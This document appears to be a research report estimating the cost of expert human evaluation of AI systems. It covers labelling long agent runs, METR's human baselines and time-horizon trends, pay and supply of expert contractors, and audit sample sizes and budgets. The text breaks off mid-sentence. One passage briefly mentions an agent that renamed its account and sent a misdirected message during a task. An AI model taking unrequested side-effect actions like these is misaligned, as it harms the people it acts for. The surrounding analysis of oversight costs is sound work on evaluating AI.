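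None of these projects published the reading time of each run alongside its length. The annotators for *OSReward* labeled runs of about a dozen to 100 steps on a purpose-built website. If the website logged the time spent on each run, the team could estimate how reading time grows with run length without collecting new labels.

### Estimates for an eight-hour run

Without such data, the best available estimate scales up the short runs. If a run of length L₀ took T₀ hours to label, a run of length L would take

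T = T₀ × (L / L₀)^b

where b describes how reading time grows. If b is 1, a run twice as long takes twice as long to read. If b is 0.5, reading time grows with the square root of length, so a run four times as long takes twice as long to read. The value 0.5 is only an illustration of slower growth.

An eight-hour run is 41 times as long as the average recording in *AgentHorizon*. The table also includes an estimate that uses the time per step from Who&When and assumes the eight-hour run has 1,000 steps, or about two a minute. Costs are calculated at $100 an hour.

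| Starting point | Proportional growth (b = 1) | Slower growth (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| All review, *AgentHorizon*: 3.15 hours for 12 minutes of recording | 129 hours, $12,900 | 20 hours, $2,000 |
| Decisive error, Zhang and colleagues: 27.5 minutes for 22 steps | 21 hours, $2,100 | 3.1 hours, $310 |
| One failure verdict, *AgentHorizon*: 15 minutes for 12 minutes of recording | 10 hours, $1,000 | 1.6 hours, $160 |

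The figures range from 1.6 to 129 hours, a factor of about 80. The highest is probably too high, because writing clear instructions and learning the task don't take 41 times as long for a run that is 41 times as long. A person clicking through a familiar task also does more per minute than an agent waiting for a program to finish. The lowest figure comes from reviewers who expected every run to fail, and certifying that an eight-hour run succeeded would take longer.

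Labeling time could plausibly grow more slowly than run length when runs have long uneventful stretches. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions in 22 minutes but made only two changes outside its own memory, the new account name and the misdirected message. A reviewer with a list of such changes could find the side effects in minutes, however long the agent waited. The list wouldn't reveal a wrong assumption carried from one step to the next, like the one about room prices. To catch those errors, a reader has to compare distant parts of the log, and in the worst case labeling time could grow faster than run length.

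Ten experts working 40 hours a week could label 250 eight-hour runs a week at 1.6 hours each, but only three at 129 hours each. A spot check of 100 runs would cost $16,000 at the faster rate and $1.29 million at the slower one.

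## What it costs to have experts do the task themselves

An expert who judges a report or an agent's run can say whether the work is good, but usually not how long a skilled person would have taken to do it. To measure that, evaluators need human baselines, in which skilled people do the task themselves. Evaluators need several of these baselines because people work at different speeds and some fail. At GDPval's ratio of 0.27 hours of review per hour of work, one grader could judge the result of an eight-hour task in about two hours, while four people attempting the task could spend 32 hours in total.

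### When evaluators need a baseline

A developer who wants to know whether a proxy tracks quality can usually skip expert baselines, because experts can judge the outputs directly. Baselines are needed when nobody knows how hard a task is or what a good result would look like.

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work, so every task needs a human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, ran each model on many tasks and fitted a curve that can be written as

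p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time skilled people take on the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Having people do a task can also set the pass mark for models. RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, scores each attempt but has no natural pass mark. Kwa and colleagues used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the mark a model had to reach.

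A successful human attempt also shows that the task is possible. METR had at least one person complete each task, though some were its own staff working under looser conditions, whose times it excluded. Timed attempts at the SWE-bench Verified problems might have exposed the tests with hidden requirements that OpenAI found in its audit.

### What METR spent in 2025

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human baselines, which took 2,529 hours. The tasks came from RE-Bench, HCAST (a broader set of software tasks), and a set of very short tasks they wrote themselves, such as picking out which file is a shell script.

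| Collection | Tasks | Length | Human attempts | Tasks with estimated times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short software actions | 66 | 1–30 seconds | 249 | 0 |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | About 460 | 21 |
| RE-Bench | 6 | Set at 8 hours | About 100 | 0 |

The short actions took almost no time, so the 558 attempts at longer tasks averaged about 4.5 hours each. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience made those attempts in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio so reviewers could check for cheating.

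METR pays at least $50 an hour, and its recruitment notice *Contractor Software Engineers* offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. One of the paper's authors put the cost of baselining at over $150,000, excluding bounties for task writers and the software for running the attempts. That comes to at least $59 an hour over the 2,529 hours. At $100 an hour, they would have cost about $253,000.

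The paper doesn't split the hours between collections, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If all 100 or so RE-Bench attempts lasted eight hours, they took about 800 hours, which would cost $80,000 at $100 an hour, or about $13,000 a task. That leaves about 1,700 hours for HCAST, or about six hours for each of its 286 usable times.

The $150,000 comes to about $11,500 for each of the 13 models in the 2025 paper. METR then used the same collections for models released up to November 2025, which lowered the cost per model further.

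### What the bonuses did to the times

HCAST contractors earned bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. Without a speed bonus, someone paid by the hour has no reason to hurry. But contractors also had a reason to drop a task that was going badly. METR kept only 62% of the attempts, because the rest had failed or had problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post, argues that METR made hard tasks look too short by mostly stopping attempts at about eight hours and averaging only the successful times. The post gives the example of two hypothetical tasks, one taking between 1 and 10 hours and the other between 1 and 100, with every time in each range equally likely. With an eight-hour limit, the successful attempts at both tasks fall evenly between one and eight hours. Both would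 look like four-hour tasks under METR's averaging method, although the second takes over 50 hours on average. The results would differ only in their failure rates, 22% for the first task and 93% for the second, which the average leaves out.

METR estimated the time for the contributor's own task because nobody completed it under baseline conditions. The estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. The contributor trusts the playtester, but METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and only 10 for the hard one.

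When the contributor repeated the analysis without the tasks whose human times were estimated, the trend hardly changed. One explanation in the post is that the models of early 2025 failed nearly all of these tasks, so their exact lengths made little difference. That was no longer true a year later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 tasks in METR's enlarged collection that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, also says that the times for long tasks are estimated more often than those for short ones.

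### How far the horizons move

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the enlarged collection of 228 tasks. METR typically collected about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. In the 2025 paper, 12% of the tasks (21 of 169) had estimated times.

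METR's formula depends only on the ratio of t to h. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the trend's doubling time would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time in METR's data moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a measured horizon of 27 hours, the true value would then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a person's failure after eight hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that.

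The trend could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, because the human times for those tasks would be too short. Newer models succeed on more of the hard tasks, so their horizons would be understated more than those of older models. The true doubling time would then be shorter than measured. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test this.

Completion times differ even more between contractors and insiders than among contractors. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. METR has good reason to use contractors, since they start with as little background as the AI does. But insiders could set a baseline in less time and for less money. An insider who charges $250 an hour and finishes in a fifth of the time costs the same as a contractor who charges $50 an hour.

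### The November 2026 update

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), contractors needed eight hours or less for most of the tasks behind the original measure, and by early 2026 even the enlarged collection had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. In May, METR added a warning to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

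METR responded in November with a new set of harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, so many of the longest human times on the new scale are probably estimates.

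The update also says that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This makes baselines harder to use, because METR would have to find better people or give them more time to get a human score that models haven't already reached.

A program can't grade the update's open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation, so a human baseline needs one expert to do the work and others to judge it against the model's version. If reviewing takes 0.27 times as long as doing the task, each judge would add about seven hours to a 27-hour task.

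### How the price grows

If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every 3.6 months, in a year it will be

27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 272 hours

The table applies the same growth to other dates. It shows the cost at METR's $50 minimum and at $150 an hour, which is the advertised $100 plus a third of the maximum bonus.

| Date | Horizon | One attempt at $50 an hour | One attempt at $150 an hour | Four attempts at $150 an hour | Full-time weeks per attempt |
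|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | $1,350 | $4,050 | $16,200 | 0.7 |
| May 2027 | 86 hours | $4,300 | $12,900 | $51,600 | 2.1 |
| November 2027 | 272 hours | $13,600 | $40,800 | $163,200 | 6.8 |
| May 2028 | 864 hours | $43,200 | $129,600 | $518,400 | 22 |

Failed attempts raise these costs. METR kept 62% of HCAST attempts, and at that rate it would need about 1.6 attempts for each usable completion time. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, each usable time in November 2027 would cost about $22,000 at the lower rate and $66,000 at the higher one. Twenty tasks with four attempts each would take about 21,800 hours, nearly nine times the total for the 2025 study, and cost $1.1 million to $3.3 million.

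Some of the tasks would also have to be longer than the horizon, because if a model can do most of the tasks in a collection, evaluators can't tell how much longer a task it could handle. One attempt at a task twice as long as the November 2027 horizon would cost $27,200 at METR's minimum.

The growth rate is the weakest part of this calculation. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, the horizon after a year would be about 350 or 220 hours. A return to the long-run rate would change the result much more. METR (2026) reported in January that the long-run doubling time was still 196 days when it combined its enlarged collection with the older measurements of early models. At that rate, the horizon would be about 98 hours after a year, and an attempt would cost $4,900 at METR's minimum. Forecasts have also been too high. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours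 by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it, though the tasks behind the November figure are harder than those Cotra had in mind.

Even the highest prices in the table are small next to a large developer's budget, and evaluators can reuse a baseline for many models. But models now outgrow tasks quickly. Suppose a task is useful while its length is between four times and a quarter of the best model's horizon. The horizon doubles four times over that range, which takes about 14 months. An evaluator who buys a $163,200 set of four attempts in November 2027, when the task is as long as the horizon, would have about seven months left to use it.

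### Will anyone take a seven-week task?

METR's recruitment notice asked contractors for at least 16 hours of work, in their own time, before the end of January. A 272-hour task would take 17 times that minimum. Someone working on it 16 hours a week alongside a job would need about four months, and models' time horizon would have more than doubled by then. To have human times ready when it evaluates a new model, METR would have to start timing people before the model exists.

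The work would take about seven weeks full-time. The minimum rate of $50 an hour is equivalent to about $104,000 a year, which may not persuade an experienced engineer to leave a secure job for a short contract. A rate of $150 an hour is equivalent to $312,000 a year, so higher pay could probably solve this part of the problem.

Higher pay may not persuade experts to work without AI tools. METR's progress report describes a separate study of how much AI speeds up software developers, which required them to do some of their work without it. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. In a month-long baseline, experts would have to give up AI for much longer. The baseline would also produce hundreds of hours of recordings that somebody would have to check for hidden AI use.

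A contractor who gave up after 150 hours would have cost $7,500 at the minimum rate, and the attempt would show only that the task takes that person more than 150 hours. METR averages only the successful attempts, so its estimate would leave out even that information.

Splitting the task among several people would make recruitment easier, because ten contractors could each do about a week's work. Cotra points out that month-long software projects usually divide into parts, unlike fixing a single bug. But the total cost would be at least as high, because somebody has to plan the division. Cotra suggests that planning it precisely for a six-month project might take two months.

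Dividing the work would also change what the measured time means. METR says on its results page that a thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. If a 272-hour project consists of ten 27-hour pieces, a model that can do each piece may be able to do most of the project, and the 272 hours would overstate the difficulty. One of Cotra's colleagues therefore proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need. Timing real teams would cost even more. Ten people working for three weeks is 1,200 hours, or $60,000 at METR's minimum rate, so evaluators would probably have to estimate team time instead of measuring it.

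### What could replace timing

Estimates are the obvious substitute for timed attempts, and METR already relies on them. It bases them on experts' judgement, the lengths of similar tasks, and the times from test runs in which staff check that a task works. Paying five engineers $100 an hour to spend one hour each estimating the length of a 272-hour task would cost $500, while a single timed attempt at $50 an hour would cost $13,600.

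Biased time estimates can distort how fast time horizons appear to grow, as well as the horizons themselves. SWE-bench Verified includes annotators' estimates of how long each problem takes. Kwa and colleagues found that these were too low for the easiest problems, compared with the times of METR's contractors. Horizons calculated from the estimates doubled about every 70 days, while those from METR's own collections doubled every 104 days for models of the same period. The low estimates for easy problems made older models look worse than they were, so progress looked faster.

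Evaluators could check their time estimates by timing experts on a random sample of tasks. With 20 tasks of 272 hours each, they could pay for one timed attempt at each of four tasks and use the results to correct all 20 estimates. That would cost $54,400 at the minimum rate, compared with $272,000 for timing every task once. Four results would allow only a rough correction, and an unfinished task would give only a lower limit on the time needed, but evaluators would learn whether their estimates were off by a large factor.

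Using records of past projects would avoid paying people to repeat the work. GDPval did a version of this by having professionals report how long their own work had taken. But such records come from people who already knew the project, and in METR's small test those people were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders. The project's goals may also have changed, so the recorded hours may include work that the final version doesn't need. Models may also have seen the finished project in training. HCAST's labels distinguish tasks whose solutions are public from those that only METR has seen, and only 32 of the roughly 170 tasks in the 2025 paper are in HCAST's most private group. The author who disclosed the $150,000 estimated that using only those 32 tasks would make the error bars about 2.3 times as wide.

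Human time may also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI systems, although difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, AI success rates do not fall as human completion time rises. An evaluator who paid for long baselines on such projects would learn little about which ones a model can do.

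A competition would measure how well people can do the task, without timing anyone. The organiser would pay for prizes and judging, and most entrants would work for nothing. The scores could set a pass mark, much as the average score does in RE-Bench. But entrants choose which contests to enter and don't usually log their hours, and the organiser could do little to stop them from using AI.

Evaluators can also fix the hours in advance instead of timing a whole project. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

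An attempt of this kind costs $800 at $100 an hour no matter how capable the model becomes, and participants can keep using AI. The result compares two assistants but doesn't measure how long the task takes a human, so it can't extend the time-horizon scale. It is also less reusable than a baseline, because each new model needs new participants who haven't seen the task.

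## Who the experts are, what they are paid and how many there are

AI developers usually buy expert labels from firms that recruit professionals as contractors. According to Bloomberg Government's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing pitch themselves as something like Uber for people who train AI. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, entered the business in 2025. These firms have far more people registered than work in any given week, which matters most to buyers who need a rare specialty quickly.

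### How a vendor produces labels

Vendors recruit constantly, and software does much of the screening. At Mercor, an AI interviews applicants by video (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026). For a six-week project advertised in Mercor's *Medical Expert*, doctors submit a résumé, take a 25-minute interview and hear back within a few days. But one copywriter told a reporter that Mercor's offer came a few weeks after the interview, and that the job required a background check and monitoring software on the copywriter's own computer.

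Doctors who accept Mercor's *Internal Medicine Expert* job get an onboarding document and an invitation to office hours, and they start work once Mercor approves their onboarding. They also attend calibration sessions for their specialty. Mercor accepts both residents in their final year of training and senior attending physicians, so a buyer of "physician labels" should ask how senior the physicians are.

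Several people handle the work. On one Mercor project, contractors spent several hours on each task, writing a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric, and other contractors then reviewed it. On other projects, people grade rubrics or use them to grade a model's answers.

Vendors send results to the AI developer in batches, and a project often pauses while the developer checks whether the data helped. The developer may then ask for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task take longer, the vendor's quote is too low, and the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. *AgentHorizon*'s vendor also underestimated the work, needing three times the hours it had quoted.

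There is little public evidence on how much finished work vendors reject or send back. Stops and starts in the work are a problem for spot checks because readers who calibrated together in March may have left by May, and the vendor then has to train a new group whose standards may differ.

### What experts earn

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* is the widest comparison of current pay. It collects rates from the vendors' public job boards, which listed hourly rates for 3,988 open roles on 4 December 2026. The table gives the lowest and highest platform medians in each field. These cover roles in all locations, except in science, where they cover only roles open to US residents. The third column adds offers for particular specialties. The offers for software engineers, lawyers and physicists come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites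 Bloomberg, and the offer for exploration geophysicists comes from AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*. The last column adds 50% to the medians for the vendor's share.

| Field | Platform medians, per hour | Particular offers, per hour | Medians plus 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | $30–110 | Up to $120 | $45–165 |
| Law | $20–141 | Up to $400 (civil rights attorneys) | $30–212 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37–180 | $130–300 (internal medicine) | $56–270 |
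| Finance and accounting | $18–180 | – | $27–270 |
| Mathematics and science | $90, all platforms together | $170 (condensed matter physicists), $80–90 (exploration geophysicists) | $135 |

These are advertised rates, and job boards don't show how many hours anyone worked at them. The gaps between platforms partly reflect where they hire, but they remain large among roles open to US residents, where the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The same job title can also cover different levels of qualification, so a platform that fills "law" roles with paralegals will have a lower median rate than one that wants litigators.

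A few people earn much more. In November 2025 Surge AI was offering up to $1,000 an hour to startup chief executives and venture capital partners, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg story. Mercor's contract listings at the time ran from $20 to $185 an hour.

Rare expertise doesn't always pay well. Exploration geophysicists get no more than the median for all mathematics and science, although few people can judge a model's interpretation of a magnetic survey. Pay seems to depend more on what experts could earn elsewhere. When Mercor paid doctors for a short survey, it put a physician's expected wage at about $128 an hour, and its rates for internal medicine start just above that. Doctoral students have lower-paid alternatives. Handshake paid $60 to $100 an hour in 2025, compared with $23 for a teaching assistantship, according to TBPN Digest's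 *Handshake CEO Garrett Lord* (2025).

### What the customer pays on top

The best evidence on how much of a customer's payment the vendor keeps comes from Mercor's financial documents. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Customers therefore pay about $150 for every $100 that reaches an expert.

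Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If contractors' pay was its entire cost of sales, clients paid $137 and then $149 for an hour that earned the contractor $100. Mercor expects a margin of 46% next year and 56% in 2030, which on the same assumption would raise the price to $185 and then $227. Some of the increase in margin would probably come from selling other products, such as simulated offices in which agents practise, so the markup on an expert's hour may grow by less.

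The earlier worked example assumed that the vendor adds a third. If the vendor adds half instead, the full cost of a label on the 60-page report rises from $1,093 to $1,230.

### Market rates and research rates

Researchers who estimate the cost of human work assume hourly rates that differ by a factor of seven or more. METR assumed $150 an hour when it compared what people and AI agents spend to speed up the training of a small language model. It estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

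METR's figure is more than software contractors earn on these platforms, where the highest median is $110 an hour. But it is almost exactly what a customer would pay a vendor for a contractor who earns $100, so it is a reasonable estimate of what a developer would pay and too high an estimate of what an expert earns. Starace and colleagues used $100 an hour for grading code, which is about right if a laboratory hires graders directly. *MAADBench* assumes $20 an hour for reading agent runs, which is too low for most professionals.

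### How many experts there are

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company has more than five million experts in its network. The post announces new funding at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody describes these experts as "getting paid to train frontier AI models", but that can't mean regular work for most of them. Two-thirds of Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 is $409 million, which would be about $82 each if shared among five million people.

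About 30,000 professionals were working for Mercor each week around the start of 2026, which is 0.6% of its network. The true share may be somewhat higher because the two counts are several months apart. Even so, anyone who plans a project from the size of a vendor's network will badly overestimate how many people are available.

The same caution applies to the other firms' totals. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates. Handshake's pool of 500,000 PhDs and three million master's students comes from its university job site, and many of these people have presumably never labelled anything. On Prolific, experts make up 30% of participants.

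Revenue gives a better idea of how fast the work is growing. The Information reported that Handshake's revenue from AI training was running at nearly $1 billion a year in April 2026, up from $550 million in January and $5 million to $10 million a year earlier. These gross figures include the money that goes to contractors.

Customers compete for the same experts. Mercor now sells its network's services to banks and other large companies as well as AI laboratories, and it expects startups and large companies to bring in more revenue than the laboratories by 2028.

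### Part-time work

Most of these experts have another job or are looking for one. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, full-time employees with a side job and new graduates with advanced degrees. One pediatric hospitalist in San Francisco spends 10 hours a week on this work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). The default in Mercor's internal medicine listing is 20 hours a week.

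Mercor's payments to contractors suggest that 10 hours a week is closer to normal. They averaged about $15.7 million a week in the first half of 2026. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $525 each, which is 10.5 hours at $50 an hour or 5.2 hours at $100. If more than 30,000 people were working by the spring, the average hours would be lower.

### A throughput example

Evaluating 300 long reports takes 2,400 expert hours if two experts each spend four hours on every report. Finishing within a week would require 60 experts working 40 hours each, or 240 working 10 hours each.

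If everyone first spends two hours learning the instructions, as the annotators did in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, the full-time group has to grow from 60 to 64 people. The part-time group has to grow from 240 to 300, because two hours is a fifth of each part-time expert's working week.

Whether 300 experts are available depends on the field. The table compares a broad specialty, such as internal medicine, with a narrow one, such as mineral-exploration geophysics. It assumes that the vendor's network includes 100,000 people in the broad field and 500 in the narrow one, and that 0.6% of the people in each group work in a given week, as at Mercor. It leaves out training time.

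| | Broad specialty | Narrow specialty |
|---|---|---|
| People in the network (assumed) | 100,000 | 500 |
| Working in a given week | 600 | 3 |
| Hours available at 10 each | 6,000 | 30 |
| Time to deliver 2,400 hours | 0.4 weeks | 80 weeks |

The vendor could fill the broad order even if half of its 600 active doctors were busy on other projects. For the narrow order, it would have to recruit many people who aren't already working for it. If it recruited 50 people, a tenth of the field, they would deliver 500 hours a week and finish in about five weeks. To finish in one week, it would need 240 of the 500 people it knows in the field.

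The narrow job would also be cheaper. At the advertised rates, 2,400 hours of geophysicists' time would cost the customer roughly $290,000 to $320,000, compared with $470,000 to $1.1 million for the doctors. A budget that shows only the price would make the geophysics project look easier.

Better models can also slow the same experts down. One linguist had been writing three or four rubrics a week for questions that a model couldn't answer. By late 2025 the linguist was lucky to finish one, because the model kept finding the right papers. Judging answers is a different job from writing such questions, but experts could have similar difficulty finding a strong model's rare mistakes.

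Every new subject also needs its own experts, instructions and calibration. Contrary Research argues that the range of expertise required grows as models become more capable, so a vendor with plenty of doctors may still have to start from scratch when the next request is in another field.

### Secrecy and security

Contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements and usually know the customer only as "the client". This protects a laboratory's plans, but experienced labellers can't describe their past work to another vendor, which then has to test them from the beginning.

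A security breach can cut a developer off from a supplier of experts. In March 2026 attackers reached Mercor through outside software that the company relied on, and Meta paused its work with the firm. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor lost the Meta account because of the breach, and the work had not resumed by late July. Spot checks are especially sensitive because readers see outputs from an unreleased model. A developer could require experts to use its locked-down machines, but some part-timers would decline, and each new reader would take longer to set up.

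Experts also have confidential information from their jobs. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* quotes Foody as saying that Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces, though he concedes that "there are things that happen". Some contractors still have their day jobs, and a banker who can't show an example from work has to invent one, which takes time and may be less realistic.

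Immigration rules shrink the pool further. Mercor has told applicants for healthcare work that it can't support people on H-1B visas or on the work permits that science graduates often use to stay in the United States. This restriction would exclude many scientists and engineers.

### Experts who let AI do the labelling

Vendors forbid contractors to use AI because their customers are paying for human judgement, but some contractors use it anyway. One retail specialist's job was to find requests that a model would fail at. The target time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The specialist switched off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Copilot for ideas, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

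Employees of data companies say they constantly fight such work, but the public evidence is limited to individual accounts, which don't show how common it is. METR also found forbidden AI use in some of its human baselines.

Even modest chatbot use by experts would bias a spot check. Suppose the proxy overrates outputs by 30 points, and a fifth of the expert labels come from a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the proxy. Those labels would match the proxy's scores, so the measured gap would fall to 24 points. Hiring more experts wouldn't correct the error if they all used the same chatbot.

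### Working conditions and label quality

Time pressure also makes records of working time less accurate. A television producer working for Mercor, afraid of losing the job after going over the target time, switched off the tracker to read instructions and kept working unpaid after the time ran out. If many people do this, vendors' logs understate review time, and buyers who use them to plan their next project will set targets that are too short.

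Contractors rarely have much bargaining power. Most contractors interviewed for a 2026 investigation said that demands rose, deadlines shrank and pay fell as projects went on, and that vendors replaced people who couldn't keep up. By then, lawyers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months, arguing that it controls its contractors closely enough to make them employees. Mercor responds that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time. Nobody has published a comparison of label accuracy under tight and relaxed deadlines, but the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study made more mistakes as a session went on, even without a supervisor pressing them.

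### Whether higher pay brings more experts

In broad fields, the supply of experts has grown quickly to meet demand. Handshake's AI-training revenue grew at least a hundredfold in a year, which required many more hours of work. Pay doesn't seem to have risen much. Handshake paid PhDs $60 to $100 an hour in June 2025, and its median hourly pay for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $75 in December 2026.

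A poor job market probably explains part of this. Late in 2025 Mercor ended a video-tagging project that paid $21 an hour and invited the same people to do the same job for $16, and thousands joined. The work was unskilled, but the response shows that many people had nothing better available. If hiring recovers, vendors may have to pay more just to keep the experts they already have.

There is little evidence from scarcer professions. Mercor's older medical listing offered $130 to $150 an hour, plus a $30 bonus for top performers. Its newer internal medicine listing offers $130 to $300, with the highest rate for the most senior doctors. Mercor may have found that senior physicians wouldn't work for $150, but the projects differ, and it hasn't published how many hours doctors worked at each rate.

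Higher pay could persuade more of the 500 geophysicists to take part, or persuade those who do to work longer hours. If the 50 willing people worked 20 hours a week instead of 10, the five-week job would take less than two and a half weeks. Doubling the rate might achieve that, but it can't increase the number of geophysicists in time, so a developer who needs narrow expertise has to book the experts weeks before the training run starts.

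## Audit budgets compared with the cost of training

An audit is a spot check with enough expert labels to put a margin of error on its result. The number of labels needed depends on what the developer wants to learn, and the price of each label depends on review time and pay. With mid-range values for the number and price of labels, one audit costs about $360,000. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of a large training run, but a developer may need many audits, and each one costs more if review time rises with the length of the work.

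### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a developer wants to know what share p of a model's outputs experts would reject. Experts judge a random sample of n outputs, and the share they reject is the estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of such estimates fall within two standard errors of the true share, so the margin of error d is twice the standard error. Solving for n gives

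n = 4p(1 − p) / d²

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, and n is then 1/d². For a margin d of five percentage points, that is 1/0.05² = 400 labels. If experts reject only 10% of outputs, 144 labels give the same margin, but a developer who doesn't know the rate in advance has to plan for the worst case. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

The same margin applies to the proxy–gold gap, because the proxy scores every output and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the experts' side. A change in the gap between two checkpoints (saved versions of the model) is harder to measure because both estimates have errors. With 400 labels at each checkpoint, the margin on the change is about seven points (5 × √2). With 200 at each, it is ten points, which would probably have been enough to notice the 15-point widening in Yang and colleagues' medical experiment. Adding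 many machine scores can reduce the number of expert labels needed when the machine and the experts usually agree.

If a rare failure occurs at rate p, the chance that n random outputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than 1 in 1,000, a developer therefore has to label about 3,000 random outputs and find no failures.

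Even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of producing at least one failure in a sample of 3,000, and so of failing that test. An audit that allows one failure would need about 4,700 labels to support the same claim.

These formulas account only for sampling error. If experts catch 60% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 5% of good ones, a model with a true failure rate of 20% will appear to fail 16% of the time (0.6 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%), however many labels the developer buys. In the rare-failure audit, if the readers catch only half of the failures, 3,000 clean labels show only that the rate is below 1 in 500. Doubling the sample to 6,000 would bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000 if the developer knows the catch rate, which it could measure by planting errors.

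### What the labels cost

If two experts each spend three hours on every output and the customer pays $150 an hour, each label costs $900. A vendor charges roughly $150 an hour for an expert who earns $100. The table shows the cost of reaching several margins of error.

| Margin of error | Labels, worst case | Labels if experts reject 10% | Expert hours, worst case | Cost, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
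| ±10 points | 100 | 36 | 600 | $90,000 |
| ±5 points | 400 | 144 | 2,400 | $360,000 |
| ±2 points | 2,500 | 900 | 15,000 | $2.25 million |
| ±1 point | 10,000 | 3,600 | 60,000 | $9 million |

Running the 400-label audit at 20 checkpoints would cost $7.2 million and take 48,000 hours, about 19 times as long as METR's 2025 collection of human baselines took. The rare-failure audit would cost $2.7 million, for 3,000 labels at $900 each.

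The three-hour estimate is the least certain number here. The 400-label audit would cost about $32,000 if readers only ranked research reports by preference, at about 16 minutes each, and $1.56 million if they spent 13 hours per report checking claims against the literature.

A developer can save money by spreading the labels unevenly. A hundred labels at each of 20 checkpoints would cost $1.8 million and give a rough curve. Another 300 labels at each of the three most suspicious checkpoints would cost $810,000 and bring those three to the five-point margin. The total is $2.6 million, a little over a third of the full price. This approach could miss a small problem at a checkpoint that seemed fine.

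### What a large training run costs

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the chips and energy used to train 45 frontier models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out, and found that the cost grew 2.4 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date, in 2023 dollars. That cost rose from less than $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Tenfold growth in a little over three years is about 2 times a year, slightly slower than the older trend.

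Developers rarely publish the price of a run, so outsiders calculate it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used

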